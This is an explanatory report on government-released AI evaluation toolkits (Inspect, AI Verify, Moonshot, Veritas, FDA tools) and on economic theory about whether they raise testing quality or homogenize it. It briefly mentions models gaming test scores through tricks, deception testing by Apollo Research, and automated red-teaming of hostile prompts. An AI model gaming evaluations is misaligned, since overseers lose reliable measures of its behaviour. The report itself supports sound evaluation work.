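# Effects of governments releasing their own AI evaluation toolkits

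## What governments have released, and the question about it

An AI evaluation toolkit is software for testing AI systems. Most come from companies and universities, but in recent years several governments have written their own and released them for free. Britain's toolkit, Inspect, runs tests on language models. Singapore's central bank led the development of Veritas, which checks whether a lender's credit-scoring model treats some groups of customers worse than others. The hope is that decent free tools will help firms with little testing skill test their systems better. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that wrote Inspect, claims that its open tools "lower the barrier" to high-quality evaluation. The worry is that a free toolkit with a government's name on it will lead every firm to test in the same way, build products that do little more than pass, and stop looking for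 problems the toolkit doesn't cover.

Settling which of these happens requires first knowing what the governments released, because people use the word "toolkit" for Python code, question sets, checklists and, in one case, a handbook.

### One small test, from question to score

In this report, a toolkit is a framework, test content, or both. The framework is the code that runs a test, records what the system did and computes the score, whatever the questions are. The test content is the questions, tasks, data and scoring rules. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a beginner's example that includes both. It is based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

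The example starts from a dataset, a table with a column of inputs and a column of targets. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry". The solver is the chain of steps that gets an answer from the model. In this example, it adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, then has the model criticize its reply and try again. A scorer compares the final answer with the target. The example uses a language model as the grader instead of a plain text match because the answer may run to several sentences. Inspect repeats this process for every row, calculates the share of correct answers and writes a log where the tester can read what the model wrote for any row.

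The score depends on the solver and the rows as well as the model. Removing the self-criticism step from the solver may change a model's score on the same rows, so two firms that both report a result on "the Sally-Anne test" may have run rather different tests. In the sweater row, Hannah moved the sweater herself, so her belief is true, and a model can answer without understanding false belief. Only a question about Noah, who left before the move, would require that understanding. The other row in the documentation asks where some boots were at the beginning of the story, which is a question about memory. The framework would run a dataset made up entirely of rows like these and report a score for "theory of mind" without any error or warning.

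### What the toolkits contain

The institute put Inspect online in spring 2024, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes Inspect as the basis of many of the institute's own evaluations of frontier models. Beyond the parts in the Hannah example, Inspect has components for testing agents (models that use tools over many steps) and for running model-written code in a sealed-off environment. The software changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), dated 26 September, was the tenth release that month, and by late November a companion library required version 0.3.285 or later. The package is still labelled "beta".

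That companion library, Inspect Evals, holds ready-made tests, mostly adapted from published benchmarks. The latest version found, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), came out on 23 November. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library, though most people associate its tests with the British government. The AI Security Institute helped found the library in 2024 and later paid another organization, Arcadia Impact, to maintain it. Outsiders can list their own tests in a public register, but Generality Labs accepts changes to the library's code only from contributors it has already approved. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal, counted more than 90 evaluations in September 2025. A year later the institute was advertising over 200 ready to run on Inspect.

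Singapore has separate kits for older and newer kinds of AI. The AI Verify Toolkit, at version 2.0, handles conventional models that work on tables or images. One part consists of 11 checklists with 85 criteria, which a company's staff work through by hand, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. The other part runs technical tests. The fairness tests compare error rates between groups, such as how often the model wrongly turns down people in each. The robustness tests measure a model's accuracy before and after slightly corrupting the data, for example by blurring an image. Other methods estimate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions.

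Project Moonshot is the kit for applications built on large language models. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) was at version 0.7.6 in February 2026, still in beta. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore agency behind Moonshot, also offers a rebuilt version for general use, which companies can set to run automatically whenever they change their products. The rebuilt version tests for four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It includes automated red-teaming agents, which are programs that generate such prompts. IMDA says the first batch of tests is meant for question-and-answer applications.

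Veritas is older and narrower. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* traces it to 14 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued in 2018. MAS and a group of financial and technology firms then worked out how to check a system against them. Version 1.0, released in February 2022, covered only fairness. Version 2.0 added methods for ethics, accountability and transparency in June 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023).

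The software, however, does less than the written methods. Version 2.0.2 of the *Veritas Toolkit* package computes fairness and transparency measures, but people still assess ethics and accountability using documents and checklists. In its credit-scoring example, the user supplies a model, its predictions and the true outcomes, chooses the groups to compare (by sex and marital status) and sets a fairness threshold of 80. The software calculates the fairness measures, shows how much accuracy the lender would lose by making the model fairer, and ranks the variables that contribute most to the bias. It can also change how the model treats the data to reduce that bias.

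The AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* describes Veritas as built for traditional machine learning in finance, and its developers have since merged it into the AI Verify Toolkit. The package for that purpose, AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, is an early (alpha) release. In March 2026, MAS announced a separate toolkit for generative AI and agents. MAS calls it a toolkit, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes its main feature as a handbook of practical guidance.

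Safety regulators release tools as well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, keeps a public catalogue of methods, programs and datasets that its own laboratories developed. A September 2025 entry in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* describes DRAGen, a program for testing classifiers that sort medical images into two classes. DRAGen makes artificial images from the developer's real ones and runs the classifier on them to estimate which class dominates the range between the real images. The developer should expect false alarms on unfamiliar patients if "diseased" dominates, and missed cases if "healthy" does. The FDA acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many images a reliable estimate needs. The catalogue also contains test content, such as the 100 head scans of healthy children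 that the FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* lists as a reference for assessing brain-imaging software.

### Code, questions and pass marks

A government takes a different risk depending on whether it releases an evaluation framework, releases test questions, or sets a pass mark.

With a framework, the danger comes from shared code and default settings. Firms can still ask whatever they like, but an error in the code reaches all of them. Arcadia Impact reported a similar case, in which some evaluations stopped working after a widely used outside library moved to a new version. It warned that such changes can also make tests behave differently without anyone noticing. This is more worrying, because everybody's scores would shift together and look fine.

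Developers can also train on released test content, by accident or on purpose, and firms may think they only have to check the topics it covers. A government can withhold some questions to prevent such training, as the US standards agency NIST does in one AI testing programme, but then firms cannot use those questions themselves.

A pass mark makes the score a target, so a firm whose product scores just below the mark has a reason to fix only enough to pass.

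None of the toolkits described above comes with a score that a product must reach.

| Toolkit | Framework | Test content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Yes | Small examples; users add their own | None |
| Inspect Evals | Runs on Inspect | Ready-made tests | None |
| AI Verify Toolkit | Yes | Checklists and measures; the firm brings the data | None; a summary report |
| Project Moonshot | Yes | Question sets, in the original version a separate download | None; tests can carry grading scales |
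| Veritas | Yes | Measures and sample data; the firm brings its own | The firm picks the fairness threshold |
| FDA catalogue | Separate programs | Reference scans, synthetic images | None |

The threshold in Veritas comes closest, but the firm sets it. Governments have gone much further in other fields. An official test suite is a set of tests that a government writes or adopts and that products must or may pass. Many of these suites consist of conformance tests, which check whether a product meets a written standard, not whether it is good. Conformance suites for cryptographic software and compilers have existed for decades.

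Using the AI toolkits is voluntary, though testing itself may be required. For example, a 2025 White House memo, discussed in *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deploying it, but does not include an official program for running the tests.

Singapore is moving in a similar direction with its banks. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS issued its expectations on 7 October. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI and take effect a year later, with the last parts due by October 2028. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) adds that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks. Neither account lists running Veritas among the key expectations.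 Still, a bank that has to show MAS how it manages AI risk might well find it convenient to present results from software that MAS helped build.

European officials similarly suggested in Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) that open tools like Inspect could make it easier for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The FDA expects that companies will include results from its tools in their applications to sell devices, but warns on the catalogue's front page that it has not evaluated whether any tool suits any specific use. Such uses can make a toolkit nearly compulsory even if no one decided that it should be.

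### How firms test now

The benefit of a free toolkit is measured against current practice, which Ho and colleagues call "strikingly thin". They describe a prominent law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that nearly signed a licence barring it from any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. They also cite a leading law firm that tried out an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it saved any work. These are two anecdotes, chosen by scholars who want more evaluation. But both institutions were rich and well advised, and small firms are unlikely to do much better.

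Specialists also have trouble with the ready-made tests. Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations in June 2025, and that September it collected detailed comments from eight staff at the British and American government institutes that test AI. Users did not trust the tests enough to skip their own quality checks, so several teams were repeating the same work. Some tests crashed, and others failed without anyone noticing, for instance when a model got its score through a trick. Arcadia was asking for money and so had reason to stress how much work remained, but its account is easier to believe because the faults it described were in a library it ran itself. It had asked the AI Security Institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and was left with 1.2.

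Neither source covers the weakest testers. Arcadia's interviewees are close to the top of the field, and the feedback forms miss companies that run no tests.

### Four possible effects, and what would show them

Baseline quality means how well the weakest testers test. Evidence that it had risen would be weak firms finding faults they used to miss, ideally compared with similar firms that never used the kit. Download counts don't show this, and neither does praise from expert users, who could already test competently. An increase in the number of tests is also weak evidence, because a firm that used to run none and now runs forty ready-made tests, all with rows like the one about Hannah's sweater, may know no more than it did before.

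Homogenization means that different firms come to use the same tests, settings and scoring, so that they miss the same faults. Some sameness in testing is intended. When it launched Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute named the lack of "shared standards of measurement" among the problems it wanted to address, and a buyer can hardly compare two products that were tested differently. The harm is that more faults get past every firm. Suppose two firms' tests each miss a fifth of all kinds of fault. If the misses are independent, both firms miss 4% of the kinds (0.2 × 0.2), but if they run identical tests in an identical way, both miss 20%. The sign of this harm would be a rise, after a toolkit spreads, in the share of faults that many firms miss together. A high share alone proves little, because some faults are hard to find.

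Teaching to the test means changing a product so that it passes a known test without gaining the quality the test is meant to measure. A score can rise for this reason or because the product really improved. Teaching to the test is the likelier explanation if the product does well on the released questions but clearly worse on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, and if that gap appears only after the release. Veritas shows how hard the two can be to tell apart from inside a firm. Its mitigation function adjusts a model to reduce the measured bias, which is a sensible feature, but the same software can then compute the improved score. A lender would need other data to establish whether it now treats its customers more fairly.

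Narrowing means that firms stop looking for faults that the official tests do not cover. Gaps in the kits are easy to find. For example, the technical tests in the AI Verify Toolkit take only tables and images, and DRAGen does not work for a classifier with three classes. Such gaps lead to narrowing only if a firm used to look for the missing faults and then stopped. The best evidence would be the firm's test plans and budgets from before and after the release, which firms rarely publish. The choice of firms to study would also matter. A lender with a good in-house fairness test might drop it for Veritas while a lender with no test adopts Veritas, and studying only one of them would give the wrong picture. Without access to test plans, an outsider could track the faults that surface in products after sale and see whether those on the official list become rarer while others become more common.

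## What theory predicts about a free official test kit

A free kit can replace a firm's own test or give a firm its first one. Most of the theory is about which of these to expect, and simple arithmetic shows how much the kit's effect depends on which one happens.

### Ten firms and one flaw

Suppose ten firms sell similar AI products that all contain the same flaw. Each firm has written its own test, which catches the flaw half the time, independently of the other tests. On average, five firms miss the flaw. All ten miss it only about once in 1,000 cases (0.5¹⁰).

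A government then releases a free kit that catches the flaw 80% of the time. If every firm switches to the kit, the average number that miss the flaw falls from five to two. But because the firms are now running the same test, they all miss the flaw in 20% of cases.

If the firms run the kit and keep their own tests, a firm misses the flaw only when both the kit and its own tests miss it, which happens 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5). On average, one of the ten firms misses it, and all ten miss it in about 2 of every 10,000 cases (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰).

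| What the firms run | Firms that miss the flaw, on average | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own tests | 5 | 0.1% |
| The kit only | 2 | 20% |
| The kit and their own tests | 1 | 0.02% |

How much a joint miss matters depends on what a firm does after finding the flaw. If it fixes its own product and tells nobody, the harm to customers depends on the average miss rate, and even the kit alone is a big improvement over the firms' own tests. But if all ten products run on the same language model, and a firm that finds the flaw reports it to the model's developer, that one report can protect the customers of all ten firms. All ten miss the flaw in one case in 1,000 when they use their own tests, and in one case in five when they use only the kit.

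Running both tests is best on either measure, but a firm that has the kit may still drop its own test, probably because of cost. Without the kit, a firm's own test cuts its chance of missing the flaw from 100% to 50%. With the kit, the same test cuts that chance from 20% to 10%, a fifth of the reduction for the same money. If missing the flaw would cost the firm $1 million, the kit lowers the value of the firm's own test from $500,000 to $100,000. A firm that spends $200,000 on the test then has a sensible reason to stop, and little reason to consider the other nine firms, which might have benefited from what its test found.

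### Fixed costs and unsure buyers

Many small firms have no test of their own for a free kit to replace. Writing a test costs roughly the same whether the product has a hundred customers or a hundred thousand, so small firms are the least likely to do it. Suppose a decent test costs $100,000 to build and saves the firm $20 per customer by preventing problems. Building it saves money only if the firm has more than 5,000 customers. If a free kit cuts the cost to $5,000 of staff time, testing saves money for any firm with more than 250 customers.

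If none of the ten firms had a test before the kit, all ten missed the flaw every time. In this case the kit improves both measures, cutting the average number of firms that miss the flaw from ten to two and the chance that all ten miss it from 100% to 20%. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because Veritas users have to supply their own data and the specialists Arcadia Impact interviewed were still doing their own quality checks on ready-made tests.

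A kit could also help buyers, who often can't judge an AI product before they pay for it. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of cars to explain how this ignorance can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell good from bad will pay only for average quality. Sellers of the best goods then leave because the price is too low, which lowers the average quality, and the price falls again.

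A rule that keeps out the worst sellers can stop this slide. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a product of quality q costs q to supply, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. If buyers could see quality, every sale would leave both sides better off. But they know only the average, which is 0.5, so they offer 0.75. Every seller above 0.75 leaves, the average drops to 0.375, the offer drops to about 0.56, and so on until nobody sells anything. If the government bans products below one-third, the average of the rest is two-thirds, buyers offer 1, and even the best seller can stay. A minimum of 0.6 would also keep the market working, but it would shut out sellers between one-third and 0.6, whose products are worth more to buyers than they cost to supply.

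Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) worked this out more generally. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the condition for a market with a minimum quality L:

R(q\*) = p((q\* + L)/2, q\* − L)

Here q\* is the quality of the best seller who stays, R(q\*) is what that seller could earn elsewhere, and p is the price buyers will pay, which depends on average quality and on the quantity for sale. Raising the minimum L raises average quality but also removes sellers, so welfare can rise or fall. According to the blog, a minimum helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, when demand does not fall much as the price rises, and when better quality costs little to provide. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

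Leland concluded that the market generally supplies too little quality. In a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that this conclusion no longer holds if sellers' opportunity costs are decreasing, but agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having.

None of the AI toolkits has a pass mark, so they do not impose this kind of minimum. They are closer to certification, which gives buyers information and leaves them to choose. According to the blog, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing. But buyers get this information from a kit only if firms run the tests with the same solver and settings and publish their results.

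Leland's argument is about the worst sellers, but in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) found that a minimum standard can also lead the best sellers to improve. In Ronnen's model, better quality requires a larger fixed cost, and firms compete on both quality and price. When the weakest firms improve to meet the standard, their products become more like the leaders' products, and firms compete harder on price. The leaders respond by improving their own products to make them distinct again. Ronnen concluded that a well-chosen standard raises welfare, and that the case for one is even stronger for safety products, which also benefit people who did not buy them.

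This predicts that strong firms will do more when weak firms catch up, which would be good news for test kits, but the result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed costs but had firms compete on quantity instead of price, and found that even a mild standard makes society worse off. Ronnen's leaders also gain from being better only because buyers can see that they are. If buyers of AI products can see only a kit score, the leaders have a reason to raise the score but little reason to improve anything the kit leaves out.

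### When a score brings a reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores to study this problem. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

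In the model, a principal pays an agent to do work. Here the principal can be a buyer and the agent a firm that tests its product. The firm puts effort t₁ into faults the kit covers and t₂ into faults it does not. The buyer sees only the kit score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The buyer pays a fixed amount plus α per point.

A large α makes the firm work harder on covered faults, but it also makes the firm's income depend more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore look for the α that maximizes

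B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

B is the benefit of the work to the buyer, C is its cost to the firm, and r is how much the firm dislikes risk. The buyer can't choose the firm's efforts directly. The firm adds effort on covered faults until the cost of one more unit equals α. Nothing rewards effort on the other faults, so the firm does only as much of that as it would do anyway, out of professional pride, say. Under these conditions the best reward is

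α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes more costly as the firm does more of it. C₁₂ measures how quickly effort on one kind of fault becomes more costly as the firm puts more effort into the other. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the firm drops when it adds one unit of measured effort. The numerator is the gain from that extra unit minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward when the score is noisy or the firm dislikes risk.

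As a made-up example, let C₁₁, C₂₂, B₁, B₂ and rσ² all equal 1. If the two kinds of effort do not interfere (C₁₂ = 0), the best reward is 0.5. If they compete for the same people (C₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to about 0.29. If, in addition, the faults the kit does not cover matter twice as much (B₂ = 2), it falls to zero, so a buyer who pays for high scores does more harm than good. But if work on one kind of fault makes work on the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5, with B₂ back at 1), the best reward rises to about 0.86.

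So the model's prediction for a given kit depends on the sign of C₁₂. A framework such as Inspect may well make it negative, because a firm that has learned to run the official examples can use the same code, logs and agent tools for its own tests. A fixed set of questions is more likely to make it positive, because staff who work through failures on those questions have less time for anything else. Nobody seems to have measured the sign of C₁₂ for AI testing.

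Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a harsher case in which effort is completely interchangeable between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. Their example is a home repair contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with none is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all the contractor's effort to speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A contractor who enjoys some of the work will do that much for the fixed fee and divide the effort as the homeowner asks.

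The AI toolkits follow this advice for now, in that their makers attach no reward to the score, but buyers and supervisors could still create one. A bank that expects a smoother examination after showing good Veritas results faces a positive α, even if the Monetary Authority of Singapore did not intend one. In the ten-firm example, such a reward could lead firms to run only the kit instead of both tests, which would raise the chance of a joint miss from 0.02% to 20%.

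The model also covers teaching to the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their results can also hold when the score isn't noisy but the agent can waste effort manipulating it. They suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and rewarding only the first for measured results. An AI firm could have one team run the official kit and another look for anything else, without tying the second team's bonus to the kit's score. This would keep the first task from taking effort away from the second, but the firm would have to pay for a second team.

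Holmstrom and Milgrom draw their evidence from settings such as sales forces and fast-food chains. For example, electronics companies tended to use their own salaried sales staff where each salesperson's sales were hard to measure. That fits the model, but it doesn't show how strongly a test score would redirect an engineering team.

### Staying with an early kit

A kit that is good today may be poor in five years, and firms may find it hard to stop using it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied goods that become more useful to each user as more people use compatible ones. When users cannot all switch to a new standard at once, the early switchers suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. This can keep an old standard in use after a better one arrives, which they call "excess inertia". Users may also switch too readily, because the harm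 falls on those who stay with the old standard and are left with fewer compatible users.

Test scores can work like this because a score is more useful to buyers when rival firms report the same one. Suppose each of the ten firms gains one point for every other firm that uses the same kit, and a new kit gives each user three extra points because it catches more flaws. Each firm has nine points when all ten use the old kit, and would have twelve if all ten used the new one. But the first firm to switch drops from nine points to three. The second and third also lose points by switching, the fourth breaks even, and each later firm gains.

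Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. A government that gives its kit away has in effect cut the price to zero indefinitely. A company with a better test would have to persuade customers both to pay for it and to give up comparable scores.

A kit whose questions never change misses the same flaws every year. In the ten-firm example, these are 20% of all flaws. If the government replaced the questions, and the new set also missed 20% of flaws, independently of the old set, both sets would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The ten releases of Inspect in September would not help if they changed only the code, not the questions.

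Lock-in is probably weaker for test kits than for railway gauges. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) includes two ways around it: converters, which make one standard work with another, and multi-homing, which means using several standards at once. A firm can run two kits on the same product with some extra computing and staff time. Inspect Evals is something like a converter for published benchmarks. Lock-in should be worst where a buyer or supervisor wants to compare this year's score with last year's, because a different kit would have no score from last year.

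### Two firms, one algorithm

The harm in the ten-firm example comes from firms all missing the same flaw. The Federal Reserve has raised a similar worry about banks that copy its models, and maintainers of AI tests have likewise warned of evaluation monocultures. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make outcomes worse on average, even if nothing unusual goes wrong.

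In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the top candidate still available in its ranking. If both use an algorithm that ranks A first and C second, one firm hires A and the other hires C. If the second firm had used its own recruiters, they might have ranked B first, and B may be better than C.

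The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. The second firm therefore does better on average by using a new independent ranking than by hiring the runner-up on the list its rival has just used. The second condition is that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves more good candidates behind.

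When both hold, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm is right to adopt whatever the other does. Yet the firms would hire better people overall if neither adopted it. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own recruiters, because a fresh ranking is worth more than the one its rival is using. As the algorithm improves, the second firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. It is then worse off than if both firms used recruiters, because its rival now has a more accurate ranking. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, adopting it becomes the right choice for each firm, but the overall quality of their hires is still lower than if both used recruiters.

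The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. With three candidates, qualities spread evenly around zero and normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the total was about 4% lower. With three firms and four candidates, hires averaged 0.551 in quality with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They could also construct cases in which firms would gain from hiring if they made the best choices but lose if they used the shared algorithm. Under one standard model of ranking errors, however, sharing makes no difference, and firms should use the most accurate ranking. In another case, with 15 candidates, sharing a ranking was better than using a separate, equally accurate one.

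A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculated the largest possible loss in a related model, a hiring market where firms take advice. It concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there.

The theorem does not carry over directly to test kits. Firms that hire from the same list compete for candidates, who can each take only one job, but one firm can catch a flaw without making it harder for the others to catch. In the ten-firm example, switching from 50% tests to an 80% kit lowers the average number of misses. The value of a fresh evaluation does carry over. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a hiring committee that has filled one post and must fill another. Under their first condition, it should meet again and rank the remaining candidates afresh instead of taking the second name on the old list. Similarly, a firm that has run the kit will usually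 learn more from a test somebody else wrote than from running the kit again.

### Do separate tests miss different flaws?

The once-in-1,000 figure holds only if ten separately written tests miss flaws independently. Knight and Leveson checked the same assumption for computer programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. This method works as well as promised only if the versions fail independently.

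Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random cases before it was accepted, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

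Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Based on the published statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one California program failed in all of them. By chance alone, the two should have failed together less than once.

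The faults in the code help explain this. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary count, about half the faults appeared in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that debugging removes individual slips but leaves shared misunderstandings.

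Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. The experiment does have limits. It used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment also studied people writing programs, not tests. Still, AI testers read the same papers and borrow from the same published benchmarks, so their blind spots are probably related.

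Overlapping blind spots change the ten-firm example a good deal. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, and each firm's own test catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and each test catches only 10%. Each firm still catches half of all flaws. But a hard flaw gets past all ten tests about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰), so together the firms now miss about 17% of all flaws. The kit alone misses 20%, which is only slightly worse.

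Keeping the firms' own tests also helps less than before. If the kit catches every easy flaw and 60% of the hard ones, it still catches 80% overall. Adding the firms' own tests then lowers the average number of misses only from 2 to 1.8, because those tests are good at finding flaws the kit already catches. The chance of a joint miss falls from 20% to 7%, a useful reduction but still far above 0.02%.

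Language models may both increase and reduce the variety of tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that they have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same specification. Tests should also become cheaper, so a small firm could afford to keep its own alongside the official kit. But if ten firms ask the same model to write their tests, those tests may all have the same gaps.

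### When each prediction holds

The case for a free kit is strongest where few firms tested before. If tests are independent and only two of the ten firms had one, all ten firms missed the flaw in 25% of cases before the kit (0.5 × 0.5). They miss it in 20% afterwards, even if both of those firms drop their own tests. With three testing firms, the chance that all ten missed it was 12.5% before the kit, so it rises to 20% if those three drop their tests. The average catch rate across firms still improves in both cases, provided the kit is better than the tests it replaces. A firm that gives up a test with a 90% catch rate for the 80% kit also makes its own product worse.

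If all ten firms had their own tests, most would have to keep them for the chance of a joint miss to stay at its old level of about 0.1%. The chance is 0.08% if eight firms keep their tests and 0.16% if seven do. But even one firm keeping its test cuts the chance from 20% to 10%. A government worried about joint misses could therefore get most of the protection by making sure that a few capable firms, or its own staff, keep testing in other ways, as long as they share what they find.

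The argument about buyers depends on firms publishing results, produced with the same settings, on faults that buyers care about. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning applies when money or approval depends on the score and work on the kit takes people away from other testing. The warning is weakest for a framework that makes a firm's own tests cheaper, especially if nobody outside the firm asks for a score. Lock-in is most likely if buyers want an unbroken series of scores and a second kit is expensive to run. Firms lose less protection by sharing a test the more similar their own tests already were.

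## Who uses the AI toolkits, and what they report

In theory, a free toolkit helps most at firms that had no tests, and can do harm at firms that drop a good test of their own. The known users of the government toolkits are mostly specialist testing organizations, large banks, insurers and technology companies. Many of them could test AI before the toolkits came out, so their experience is better evidence of whether the toolkits replace existing tools than of how they affect the baseline quality of testing.

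### Inspect and the specialists

In June 2026, two years after releasing Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute counted more than 240 contributors to the toolkit's code. Inspect Evals had over 200 tests by then. A contributor is someone whose changes the maintainers accepted. The count doesn't measure how many organisations use Inspect, because one company might supply ten contributors and firms that only run the toolkit unmodified aren't included.

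The most detailed account from a user is Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo, a British organization that tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, had spent about a year developing its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples through it. After trying Inspect for three months, Apollo decided to retire that framework and build all its new tests on Inspect.

Apollo had hesitated to switch to Inspect. Its own framework was efficient because it did only what Apollo needed, and Apollo could add features whenever it wanted. The framework also put more weight on type safety, which catches certain programming mistakes before the code runs. Inspect did not prioritize type safety at the time. Apollo also thought that moving its existing tests to Inspect might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

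But several organizations were separately solving the same problems, such as how to run an agent's code safely, and Apollo thought they would do better to solve them together. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks. It was impressed by Inspect's developers too, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo said it needed them. A small firm with one chatbot is unlikely to get the same support.

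The institute later wrote that Apollo had switched for "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes for agents. In its original post, Apollo used that phrase for features it expected Inspect to add. Apollo was therefore relying partly on the British government to keep funding the software, and it expected the team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

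Apollo gave up a framework but kept its questions, so it can still look for faults that nobody else looks for. That makes its switch much less worrying than the ten-firm example, in which every firm runs the same test. But Apollo did not publish a comparison of what its tests caught before and after the switch, and its claim that it would build better tests faster was a forecast.

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do on their own, also relies on Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect to run large tests on rented computers, and it contributes code to Inspect. The institute published Spiegelmock's statement in its own announcement, which was unlikely to include criticism, so the platform is stronger evidence that METR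 values Inspect than the quotation is.

Three of the best-known outside testers of frontier models now run their tests on Inspect, so an error in how it records or scores answers could affect all three. But all three employ programmers who read and repair its code, and they may well find errors that Apollo would have missed in a private framework. Apollo hopes everyone will settle on Inspect as the standard for exchanging tests, and describes it as a Schelling point, meaning a choice people make because they expect others to make it. If Inspect becomes that standard, it could be as hard to leave as the standards Farrell and Saloner studied.

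There is less evidence about use by governments and AI companies. The institute reports that other government institutions, which it does not name, have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools. Staff at the American institute gave Arcadia Impact comments on Inspect Evals in 2025, so they had at least tried the library. The institute also lists companies among Inspect's users, but names no developer of AI models in its announcement. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, wanted it to serve "governments, researchers, and labs", and the labs may use it heavily in private.

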